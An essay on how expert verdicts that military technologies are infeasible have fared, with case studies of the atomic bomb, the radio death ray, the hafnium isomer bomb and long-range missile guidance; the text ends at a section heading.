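# The Track Record of Expert Judgments That Military and Strategic Technologies Are Infeasible

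## What an infeasibility judgment claims and how to score it

An infeasibility judgment is an expert's statement that a technology cannot do a stated job, either ever or within a stated time and budget. Scientists, engineers and officers have made such judgments about many of the major weapons of the past century, including the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile, the stealth aircraft and the missile shield. Governments have sometimes acted on them. In a 1962 chapter, the British science writer Arthur C. Clarke argued that this kind of thinking led the Pentagon to nearly abandon long-range rockets for almost five years after the Second World War, while the Soviet Union went ahead and built one. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints an abridged version of the chapter. The judgments that proved wrong became famous, but hardly anyone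 collects the ones that have held up for decades.

Claims that a component is infeasible should be scored separately from claims that a system is. A component claim is about whether one part or step can work, while a system claim is about whether the whole can do its job under attack. A critic of missile defense in 1960 might have made one of each, saying that "a missile cannot hit a missile" and that "no defense can stop a large nuclear attack". The first claim was wrong, because missiles have since hit missiles many times, in tests and in war. The second has been right so far, as nobody has built a defense that could stop such an attack. A single score for "skepticism about missile defense" would hide this difference.

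A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight, called the boost phase. It then coasts through space in the midcourse phase, and its warhead re-enters the atmosphere in the terminal phase. *A Critical Meeting on the Development of Inertial Navigation* (Bollay, 1966), a memoir by an engineer who directed missile work at North American Aviation, gives the length of the boost phase as about three minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 km and takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. An interceptor is a missile or other weapon meant to destroy an incoming missile or warhead. Radars and satellites track the target, computers predict its path, and the interceptor flies to a point on that path. Early interceptor designs carried nuclear warheads, so a near miss was enough. A hit-to-kill interceptor has no explosive charge and must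 collide with its target. Countermeasures are anything the attacker does to defeat the system, such as jamming its radars or releasing decoys. A light balloon can serve as a decoy in space because there is no air to slow it down, so it coasts alongside the warhead.

### The five parts of a verdict

An expert who wants to give a complete verdict has to settle five things:

1. The job. What is the technology supposed to do?
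2. The standard of performance. How accurately, how often, at what range?
3. The deadline. By when, or never?
4. The resources. With how much money, and with which materials and knowledge?
5. The opponent. Is anyone trying to make it fail?

Few real verdicts cover all five. On December 3, 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". Bush was clear about the job (carrying an atomic bomb from one continent to another) and fairly clear about the standard (landing on a chosen target, such as a city). In the long passage Clarke quotes, he gave no budget and mentioned no defender. His deadline was vague. The Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, less than twelve years later, and Bush's supporters could argue that twelve years is "many". His advice that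 "we can leave that out of our thinking" is harder to defend, since a missile program can easily take ten years.

Changing any one of the five elements changes the judgment. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued at the start of the twentieth century that no practical machine could carry a man long distances through the air. After the Wright brothers flew, he conceded that a flying machine might be marginally possible but claimed that it could never lift a passenger as well as a pilot. Because this claim concerned a different task, it was a new judgment and needed its own refutation.

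The standard of performance matters just as much. In 1949 a distinguished scientist, whom Bollay calls only "Dr. X", told the Secretary of the Air Force that a missile with a range of two thousand miles might land within 150 miles of its target. He thought the Air Force had better stick to manned aircraft for accurate delivery. Bollay's team was promising errors of less than a mile and a half, and Dr. X doubted only that a missile could be that accurate.

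Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer shows that an infeasibility judgment can be right or wrong depending on the period it covers. Clarke tells the story in a companion chapter, which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). Babbage spent about £17,000 of government money and much of his own, and failed because nobody in his day could cut gears precisely enough. A dozen years after his death, his biographer wrote that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. The judgment was sound except for the "forever," which looked silly once the electronic computers of the 1940s did the same job by other means.

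Feasibility also depends on resources. Clarke points out that in late 1945 anyone who knew that the atomic bomb weighed about five tons could work out that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons. The German V-2, the largest rocket of the war, weighed 14 tons. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had already calculated, correctly, that a very long-range rocket must be more than 90 percent fuel, and he let the House of Lords conclude that such a rocket was impracticable. The same calculations applied to American and Soviet planners, but the weapon was infeasible only for a government unwilling to pay for a 200-ton rocket.

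Experts judging feasibility most easily overlook the opponent. An interceptor that reliably hits a lone warhead over a test range may fail when the opponent surrounds that warhead with decoys, even though every component still works.

### The grounds

A ground is the reason an expert gives for a verdict. Six of them cover nearly all the cases.

The strongest infeasibility claim is a theorem or law of nature. In 1851 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote that no self-acting machine can move heat from one body to a hotter one without outside help. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* gives the full wording. The condition about outside help matters because a refrigerator does move heat to a hotter body, but only by drawing electrical power. Kelvin's statement is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, and it still holds.

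Even a sound theorem can mislead people who forget its conditions. Commenters on *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), a blog post by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, give the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think such flat crystals were unstable, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004. According to the commenters, the theory was right about free-standing crystals of effectively infinite size, and a loose sheet of graphene does tend to scroll up, so people who use it put it on a backing.

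A calculated physical limit depends on the expert's assumptions, even though it can look like a law of nature. Clarke's best example is a 1926 paper by Professor A. W. Bickerton on shooting at the Moon. A gram of matter moving fast enough to escape the Earth, about seven miles a second, carries 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerin releases fewer than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself off the planet. His figures are correct, but the fuel does not have to leave the planet. It burns near the ground and passes its energy to the payload, so the ten-to-one ratio only means that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of explosive, and in practice a good deal more. (The blog's editor thinks Bickerton had a cannon in mind and not a rocket. The energy argument fails for a cannon too, because the charge stays behind.) In 1941 the astronomer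 J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would need a million tons at takeoff for every pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity at low altitude.

Extrapolation from present components is weaker still. A few years after the first flights, the astronomer William H. Pickering considered how fast an airplane could go. The power an airplane needs grows as the cube of its speed, so if 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour takes 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower. Pickering saw no hope of that "with our present devices". He was right about the cube law, but he assumed engines would not improve, and by the time he died in 1938 airplanes were flying at 400 miles an hour.

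A different objection is that a technology would be untestable or unreliable. The expert accepts that each part might work but doubts that anyone could know whether the whole system will, either because too many parts must work at once or because the first realistic test would be in war.

An infeasibility judgment rests on cost when the claim is that a technology could work but nobody could afford it. Pickering also made this argument, writing that even if a machine did cross the Atlantic with a passenger or two, only a man rich enough to own a yacht could pay for the trip. In arguments about defense, cost usually takes the form of a cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. At a ratio of three, the defender must spend three billion dollars to counter another billion dollars' worth of missiles.

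The last ground for calling a technology infeasible is an opponent's response. An expert may accept that the machine would work but argue that the other side will keep finding countermeasures.

Infeasibility judgments should age differently depending on their grounds. Improvements in components gradually weaken a judgment based on extrapolation but don't affect one based on a law of nature. Their effect on a judgment that depends on an opponent is much less clear, because the opponent's components improve too.

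### Refuted, standing, sidestepped

An infeasibility judgment is refuted if the technology later did the stated job to the stated standard. It is standing if nobody has refuted it but somebody still could. It is sidestepped if the obstacle was real but stopped mattering because the requirement changed.

Bollay gives a clear example of sidestepping. In 1949 the Air Force wanted a long-range missile at least ten times as accurate as the best gyroscopes and accelerometers of the day allowed. His company designed the Navaho, a winged cruise missile that could correct its course by tracking stars. Thermonuclear warheads arrived in the early 1950s and were so powerful that a missile carrying one did not need such accuracy. The Air Force turned to ballistic missiles, and the Navaho was obsolete before its engineers had finished it. The accuracy problem remained, but the Air Force no longer had to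 solve it to get a usable weapon.

A judgment that a technology will never work covers every design anyone will ever try, so one success refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it. A judgment with a deadline can be confirmed. The forecast "no one will fly an ICBM before 1950", for example, was confirmed on the first day of 1950. Without a deadline, the best score an expert can normally hope for is "standing", unless the judgment can be proved from a law of nature that really applies to the case. A cutoff is still useful for undated judgments, because otherwise a skeptic is marked wrong however late the technology arrives. Yudkowsky suggests not counting a prediction of impossibility as an error if the technology took more than, say, seventy years to arrive. That number is arbitrary, but it is about the length of a life, and few defense planners look further ahead.

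An infeasibility judgment can be reasonable even if it later proves wrong. Yudkowsky counts a wrong judgment as reasonable if, given what was known at the time, the argument for possibility would have been the weaker one after a fair hearing of both sides. He could think of very few wrong judgments that pass this test.

### Clarke's law

The popular view of infeasibility judgments comes from Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The book grew out of essays he wrote for *Playboy*, according to his foreword, transcribed in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025). Clarke's first law is that "a distinguished but elderly scientist" is "almost certainly right" when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. For physicists, Clarke defines "elderly" as over thirty.

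Arthur C. Clarke sorts mistaken judgments of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke's example is Simon Newcomb, whose verdict against powered flight covered only known substances, machinery and forces. Newcomb allowed that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralize gravity, might change things. But the Wrights flew without any such discovery, by putting a gasoline engine on wings, so he was wrong even on his own limited terms. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts but does not allow that a vital fact might still be undiscovered. Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were using the spectroscope to determine it from starlight.

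Clarke's scheme is good, and his examples are hard to dispute. But he chose them because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Nearly all of them also involve overcoming nature rather than an opponent, and neither of his two categories has an obvious place for an expert who expects an enemy to adapt.

Clarke's law also depends on predictions having no dates. A scientist who says something is possible but names no year can never be proved wrong. Clarke did name a year in a Caltech magazine article about life in 2001, where he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by then, and they did not. In *Profiles* he goes further than the law, writing that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice" if people want it badly enough. That condition makes the claim very hard to test, because any failure could mean that nobody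 wanted the thing badly enough.

### Whose verdicts count, and which quotations

An expert here is someone with professional knowledge of the science or engineering that the judgment depends on, or someone a government asked for advice on the matter. Bush meets both criteria. Newcomb is a marginal case because he was a great astronomer but, in Clarke's opinion, did not understand aerodynamics.

People will disagree about borderline cases. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argue at length about Mortimer Taube, who denied in 1960 that machines could play chess. One calls him a librarian whose error is of no interest. Another replies that he had a doctorate in philosophy, had co-founded an information-technology company and knew the cybernetics literature. They also disagree less than they think about what he got wrong, because Taube meant that playing chess includes seeing the board as a person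 sees it, and he apparently never denied that a machine could choose good moves.

Quotation also distorts the record, because many of the most famous verdicts have no source. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *They Didn't Say That*, nobody has found any evidence that a US patent commissioner ever declared that everything that could be invented had been. The worst case is Kelvin. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) says he called X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. Even a University of St Andrews website repeats the line "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", dated 1895, but according to Today in Science History, no authentic source is known for those words.

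In a letter of December 8, 1896, declining to join the Aeronautical Society, Kelvin did profess "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". This shows what he expected, but it is barely a verdict because it sets no standard or deadline and gives no argument to check.

The remark that airplanes are interesting toys of no military value is usually credited to the French general Ferdinand Foch, but it circulates without a primary source and has to be excluded. The closest source is a 1990 preface by the head of the French air force, which Theatrum Belli's *1911* quotes. It describes the commandant of the French war college as far from convinced, in late 1910, that flying could be more than a sport. Foch held that post at the time, but the preface does not name him, and a paraphrase written eighty years later is not enough to establish what he said.

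William Leahy, the admiral who served as chief of staff to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, is a better example. Truman's memoirs quote him as saying of the atomic bomb in 1945, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Truman was recalling the remark ten years later, but he was the person Leahy was advising. Leahy counts as an expert because of his office. His knowledge of explosives was not relevant, since the bomb drew its power from nuclear fission and not from a chemical reaction.

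## Verdicts on the atomic bomb, the death ray and the isomer bomb

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His objection was that the process used far more energy than it released. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), far more than the half MeV each proton carried. But nuclei are such small targets that only about one proton in a hundred million split one, so an experimenter had to put in about 50 million MeV for every 17 MeV released.

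Nobody has found a fault in that calculation, but Rutherford wrongly applied it to every transformation of atoms, when it covered only those in which the experimenter has to supply each projectile. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way around this limit. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only in 1932, carry no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If an atom of some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would supply its own projectiles, and about eighty doublings would use up a kilogram of a heavy element. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain it.

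The element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split its nucleus into two pieces of comparable size. Physicists named the process fission, and each fission releases about 200 MeV. Weinberger (2008) points out in *Scary Things That Don't Exist* that Rutherford spoke before anyone had demonstrated fission. People who quote him to prove that experts are always wrong tend to leave this out.

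### The doubts of 1939

The discovery of fission left open whether a bomb was possible. Early in 1939 Szilard wanted to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus gave off neutrons. By Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, thought this a remote possibility and, when a colleague pressed him, said "remote" meant ten percent. Within about two months, teams in Paris and New York had detected the neutrons.

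Niels Bohr had a better objection. He argued that the fission that physicists saw with slow neutrons came from uranium-235, a light isotope (a form of the element with fewer neutrons) that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest, uranium-238, mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by about one percent, so separating them in quantity looked hopeless. Edward Teller later recalled Bohr saying that it could not be done without turning the whole country into a factory.

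Bohr thought an atomic bomb would cost too much to build, and he was roughly right about the cost. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. But he wrongly assumed that no government would pay for it, much as Bush did with the 200-ton rocket.

Most physicists also believed that a bomb would be far too heavy. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In January 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist from Germany working in Birmingham, received a letter about critical mass calculations from a French colleague, Perrin. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the critical mass was expected to be tons of uranium, in a lump so large that the reaction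 would die out anyway.

### Why pure uranium-235 changed the answer

Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, another refugee at Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen if they considered only uranium-235. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass of a pure fissile isotope but had not put numbers into it. In March the two wrote up the result for the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). They agreed with most of the existing case against a bomb and showed which assumption it depended on.

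Frisch and Peierls explained that in ordinary uranium, collisions slow the neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them, so even a large block will not sustain a reaction. Experimenters had tried mixing in water to slow the neutrons below those energies. Frisch and Peierls thought this would fail too, and that a bomb using slow neutrons would be no good even if the reaction ran. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next uranium nucleus. Once the material reaches a few thousand degrees, it bursts its container, and within another ten-thousandth of a second it expands enough for the neutrons to escape. The explosion would therefore release only a few times the energy needed to break the container, which is no better than ordinary explosive.

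Removing the uranium-238 removes the need to slow the neutrons at all. Nobody had yet measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, but Frisch and Peierls expected on theoretical grounds that nearly every collision would cause fission. Their estimate then took four steps:

1. They assumed a fission cross-section (the target area a nucleus presents to a neutron) of 10⁻²³ square centimeters, or 10 barns, and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter.
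2. With those figures a neutron travels 2.6 cm on average before it hits a nucleus.
3. With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
4. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

The reaction would also be fast enough. A neutron moving at 10⁹ cm per second covers 2.6 cm in 2.6 billionths of a second, so the chain multiplies tens of thousands of times faster than it would with slow neutrons, and a good part of the energy comes out before the metal can fly apart. For the energy released, they derived

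E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1),

where M is the mass, r the radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. A sphere of 4.7 kg gives 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, about a tenth of all the fission energy in the metal. Frisch and Peierls put a 5 kg bomb at several thousand tons of dynamite.

The correct critical mass for a bare sphere is about 46 kg, nearly eighty times their estimate. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error to the cross-section, which they took to be 10 barns when it is 1.2. (This is Mark Chadwick of Los Alamos, not the discoverer of the neutron.) Correcting only the cross-section would make the estimate too high, at about 350 kg, because the mass in their formula grows with the cube of the distance a neutron travels, and a cross-section eight times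 smaller therefore raises it almost 600-fold. They had also assumed too low a density and ignored scattering, which bounces some escaping neutrons back into the metal, and both mistakes raised the estimate.

The conclusion still held because an airplane can carry a bomb built around 46 kg of metal as well as one built around 600 grams. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the error. But the error had large practical consequences. Frisch and Peierls had proposed separating the isotopes in about 100,000 heated tubes, which they thought would yield 100 grams of 90 percent pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing 46 kg would take well over a year, compared with six days for 600 grams.

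James Chadwick, a member of the MAUD committee that the British government set up to examine the memorandum, quickly noticed that its assumed fission cross-section of 10 barns conflicted with an American measurement he remembered. The measurement gave a cross-section of 0.003 barns for natural uranium at an energy where only uranium-235 should split. Dividing by that isotope's share of natural uranium gives about 0.4 barns. Chadwick suspected that this was too low, since the nucleus has a geometric cross-section of about 1.7 barns, and he started a program of measurements at Liverpool. By 1941, as Mark Chadwick recounts, James Chadwick was telling American visitors that pure uranium-235 would give a 99 percent chance of an explosive reaction. The MAUD report of that year called the bomb practicable.

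According to *The atomic bomb*, Frisch and Peierls built on Szilard's idea and on experiments by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, and the first self-sustaining chain reaction took place in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

That reactor ran on slow neutrons in natural uranium, with graphite in place of water. *The atomic bomb* (2026) also treats it as the proof that plutonium could be made in quantity. The reactor produced heat and plutonium but could not have exploded like a bomb, so the limit on slow-neutron bombs still held.

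### The death ray

The memorandum reached the government through Henry Tizard, who headed its scientific committee on air warfare (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). The committee had dealt with a radiation weapon before. Early in 1935 an Air Ministry official asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the government's Radio Research Station, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its pilot. Inventors had been offering the ministry such death rays for years. The ministry had promised £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, but nobody had won the money.

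Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes the pilot in it as 75 kg of water with a cross-section of one square meter. The beam had to warm him by 2°C, enough to give him a fever, in ten minutes at a distance of 600 meters.

Heating that much water by 2°C takes about 630,000 joules, so doing it in 600 seconds takes about 1,050 watts. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere with an area of 4π × 600², or 4.5 million square meters, and the pilot takes up only one of those square meters. The transmitter would therefore need about 4.7 billion watts. An antenna that concentrates the beam 158-fold (22 decibels) reduces this to 30 million watts, compared with the 10,000 watts radiated by the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry.

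The assumptions favored the death ray, since the pilot is assumed to sit in the open and absorb all the energy that reaches him. A metal aircraft's skin would shield him. Austin (1999) adds in *Precursors to Radar* that the weapon's operators would be in more danger than the target.

Wilkins remembered the question differently. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, Watson-Watt's note asked for the power needed to heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a range of 5 km and a height of 1 km, and Wilkins guessed that the water represented an airman's blood. Assuming the same ten minutes, target area and antenna, this would take about 250 million watts. The two versions differ by a factor of eight, but both require far more power than a 1935 transmitter could produce.

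When Wilkins reported that the death ray was hopeless, he suggested that radio might detect aircraft instead. Post Office engineers had noticed that passing airplanes disturbed their reception. Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* dates this observation to 1931–32. Watson-Watt told the committee he was turning to the "less unpromising" problem of detection, and Wilkins did a second calculation.

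Austin reconstructs the calculation of the radio echo from a bomber. The bomber's metal wings, about 25 meters across, act as an antenna for radio waves 50 meters long. If the bomber is 6 km up and 6 km away, and so 8.5 km from the transmitter, each ampere of current in the transmitting antenna produces a field of 14.1 millivolts per meter at the aircraft. This field drives 1.54 milliamperes through the wings, which radiate a field of about 15 microvolts per meter back to the ground. Short-wave stations commonly ran 15 amperes, so the echo would be around 230 microvolts per meter, or about 100 after an allowance for losses, which ordinary receivers could pick up. Watson-Watt worried that the calculation had "a factor of ten wrong", but thought even that would not be fatal.

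Both calculations follow a radio wave as it weakens with distance, but they differ in how much power has to arrive. At 8.5 km, the 15-ampere transmitter puts roughly a tenth of a milliwatt on each square meter of the bomber. Only the power that arrives can heat the pilot, and this is about ten million times too little to give him a fever. Detecting the bomber takes far less power because a receiver can amplify a faint echo.

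On February 26, 1935, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the Daventry beam while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and the committee's observer watched a cathode-ray tube nearby. They had wired two antennas so that the direct signal cancelled out and only a reflection would show. According to Radar Pages, they saw reflections on three passes, for about four minutes in total. By Good Friday 1939, Britain had a chain of 20 radar stations along its coast.

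The verdict on the death ray still holds for the weapon Watson-Watt considered, but it does not apply to every beam. Much shorter waves allow a far tighter focus, and with a 100,000-fold concentration the same formula gives a required power of less than 50 kilowatts. American engineers later built a millimeter-wave beam that drives people away at several hundred meters by heating their skin, though a metal fuselage would still stop the beam.

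In *Pentagon Science* (2006), David Hambling credits death-ray enthusiasts with radar and takes this as a reason for the Pentagon to fund fringe science. The credit belongs to the people who did the calculation and rejected the ray. Hambling's stronger example is Frank Whittle, the young British airman whose jet engine designs officials turned down because the engine would run too hot for any known material. But the officials were extrapolating from existing components, and metallurgists later made better alloys.

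### The hafnium bomb

Hambling was answering Weinberger's book about a weapon that its backers compared to the atomic bomb. An isomer is a nucleus stuck in an excited state, and one isomer of hafnium-178 holds 2.45 MeV and has a half-life of 31 years. It lasts that long because it spins very fast about its axis of symmetry, and quantum mechanics strongly suppresses the large change of spin it would need to drop to a lower energy state. *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (2019) puts the energy in one gram at 1.33 billion joules, equivalent to 315 kg of TNT. Each nucleus stores only about an eightieth of the energy that fission releases, but this is still far more than any chemical explosive provides. A weapon would need a way to release the energy on command.

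Carl Collins, of the University of Texas at Dallas, reported in 1999 that X-rays had sped up the emission of gamma rays from a long-lived isomer of hafnium-178. His group had aimed a dental X-ray machine at less than a microgram of the isomer and counted the gamma rays it emitted. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the count rose by a few percent at two energies, and the excess was less than three standard deviations above background. Collins's group suggested that an X-ray might lift the nucleus to an undiscovered level just above the isomer, from which it could decay freely. Collins's co-authors on *Accelerated Emission of Gamma Rays from the 31-yr Isomer of 178Hf* included staff of the Air Force Research Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories.

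Critics replied within weeks that the effect would require the nuclei to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory allowed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The (178m2)Hf Controversy* puts the factor at about ten million, based on how other nuclei of similar mass behave. The critics left open one possible explanation, that the electrons around the nucleus might somehow pass the X-ray's energy to it.

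The attempts to replicate the result went badly for Collins:

- In 2001 physicists from three national laboratories used the synchrotron at Argonne, an accelerator whose X-ray beam was about 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine's. They found nothing. Collins objected that aluminum in their target had blocked the X-rays below 20,000 electronvolts (20 keV), which he now thought did the triggering.
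- In 2002 they removed the aluminum and extended the search down to 4 keV, and again found nothing. Collins said the new target held too little of the isomer.
- The same year Collins reported a four-standard-deviation effect near 10 keV from a synchrotron in Japan. A Moscow theorist, Evgenii Tkalya, calculated that the electron mechanism he proposed was many orders of magnitude too weak.
- James Carroll, a former member of Collins's group, ran his own experiments with new collaborators and found only null results.

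Two official reviews were just as negative. JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the government, called the 1999 result "a priori implausible", and the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that the paper should never have passed peer review.

William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on a Pentagon panel about producing the isomer, accepted Collins's data for the sake of argument and calculated how much energy it would take to trigger a decay. Collins claimed one triggered decay for every 600 atoms that lost an inner electron to an X-ray of about 10 keV. At that rate, each decay requires 6 MeV of X-rays, or 12 MeV if only half the hafnium is in the excited state. Herrmannsfeldt estimated that further losses would raise the requirement to 16 MeV, while each decay releases 2.45 MeV. He also calculated that an explosive chain reaction was impossible, because the gamma rays would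 lose too much energy in the surrounding material before they could trigger other nuclei.

Production was another obstacle. The hafnium isomer differs in mass from ordinary hafnium-178 by the equivalent of 2.45 MeV, compared with about 3,000 MeV for the two uranium isotopes that Bohr had worried about separating. Weinberger gives a cost of $1 billion a gram.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, continued the work anyway. It cited the risk that an adversary might develop the weapon first, and the Pentagon's 2002 list of critical technologies gave the time between the first paper on fission and Hiroshima as "less than 6 years". The actual time was a little over six and a half years, from January 1939 to August 1945. The bigger problem with the comparison is that fission was easy to reproduce. Frisch demonstrated it in a deliberate experiment within weeks of hearing about it, and other laboratories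 soon followed. Three years after Collins's paper, nobody outside his circle had seen his effect. Weinberger's main complaint is that DARPA never paid an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment and funded only researchers who had taken part in it. In 2004 the agency cut the project's two-year, $30 million budget roughly in half, and Congress later ended the funding.

The verdict against the hafnium bomb stands, but physicists still study isomers as a way to store energy. In 2018 experimenters reported releasing energy from a different isomer, in molybdenum, through electron capture. The reported rate was about nine orders of magnitude higher than theory predicted, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and other researchers have since suggested that background gamma rays inflated it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron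 scattering*, still list the hafnium isomer among the promising candidates and calculate how its energy might be released.

### Limits on a mechanism and missing mechanisms

Rutherford's calculation for proton bombardment, the limit on slow-neutron bombs, the power needed for a radio death ray and Herrmannsfeldt's energy budget each concern one specified mechanism, and all four have held up. Rutherford's broader claim amounted to saying that no known process could release nuclear energy usefully, and it failed because scientists later discovered a new process.

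A calculated limit can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. Werner Heisenberg, who led much of Germany's wartime uranium research, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) shows that he had never calculated the figure properly. At various times he had given values from ten kilograms to several tons, and Hahn reminded him that evening that he used to say 50 kilograms, which is nearly correct. His two tons were too high by a factor of about forty, and the Frisch-Peierls figure was too low by a factor of nearly eighty. Early estimates in a new field can easily be that far off. The death ray fell short by a factor of 3,000 even on favorable assumptions, so an error of that size would not have made it feasible. Herrmannsfeldt's budget for controlled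 release has a margin of only a factor of six or seven, and would be much less convincing if anyone had reproduced the effect.

The argument that there is "no known mechanism" is weaker, but it still has some value, and it deserves more weight where people have already searched thoroughly. Collins's critics relied on it too when they said that nothing in nuclear physics could produce his effect, and they have been right for 27 years. In 1933, physicists had known about the neutron for a year and had barely begun to fire it at heavy elements. By 1999, they had decades of measurements of how nuclei absorb X-rays and gamma rays.

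### Was any mistaken pessimist justified?

Yudkowsky considers a mistaken verdict of impossibility reasonable if the case for possibility would have been weaker on the evidence of the day. This test came out of an argument about Fermi's ten percent estimate, which he had thought too low. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* he partly retracts that criticism, because every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on uranium-235. Even plutonium came from reactors that worked only because natural uranium contains a little uranium-235. It was luck that enough remained in the ground, since uranium-235 decays about six times as fast as uranium-238 and will be almost gone in a few billion years.

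One commenter defends Fermi on other grounds, replying to Yudkowsky's argument that with so many elements in the periodic table, at least one was likely to work. The commenter says the elements are not independent chances, because fission probably releases neutrons in all of them or in none, and that only one suitable starting isotope occurs in nature. Another commenter objects to calling the bottleneck absolute, since a civilization without uranium-235 could wait a century or two and spend trillions making the first batch of fissile material with particle accelerators. That is true, but it would not have helped anyone planning for the Second World War.

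Fermi did have evidence that fission would release neutrons. A uranium nucleus has more neutrons per proton than stable nuclei half its size, so the fragments start out with neutrons to spare. Ten percent therefore looks low as the probability that neutrons would appear. It is easier to defend as the probability of a usable bomb, which also needed a fissile isotope, a way to separate it and a manageable critical mass, and early in 1939 nobody had any of these. Rutherford passes the test only in part. In 1933 Szilard's case for atomic power depended on finding a suitable element, and he had not identified one, so a fair hearing would have gone against him, but it would not have justified dismissing everyone who looked for atomic power.

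The other candidates in the thread are weaker. Yudkowsky offers Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was about sixty million years old, which was wrong because nobody yet knew of nuclear reactions. Commenters point out that this estimate is not a verdict about technology. Several say Comte's claim about the stars was simply a blunder, but one defends him because Anders Ångström did not discover until the 1850s that elements absorb and emit light at characteristic wavelengths. Arthur Eddington's refusal to believe that a heavy star could collapse without limit is a weaker candidate still, because the mathematics already contradicted his view.

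In the best reply, a commenter questions how people choose the examples. Most proposed breakthroughs fail, often for reasons nobody could have named in advance, and the commenter recommends reading old journals to see how many failed. An expert who gives low odds to a new proposal that lacks strong evidence is usually right, and is being reasonable even when the proposal works. On this view, Fermi could have been justified in 1939 even though he was wrong, and a physicist who gave Collins's dental X-ray machine one chance in ten in 1999 would have been too generous.

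## The verdict that long-range missiles could not be guided accurately

Vannevar Bush doubted intercontinental missiles for years, but his verdict softened. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, traces the change through government records and Bush's own writing. On August 22, 1945, Bush told military planners he doubted that a rocket like the V-2 could ever be built with a range of more than 1,000 miles. That December he told the Senate only that a 3,000-mile rocket was impossible "for many years". In *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), he no longer called it impossible. "It can be done," he wrote, but "its cost would be astronomical" (quoted in Time's *Can Civilization Survive?*).

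### Bush's reasons

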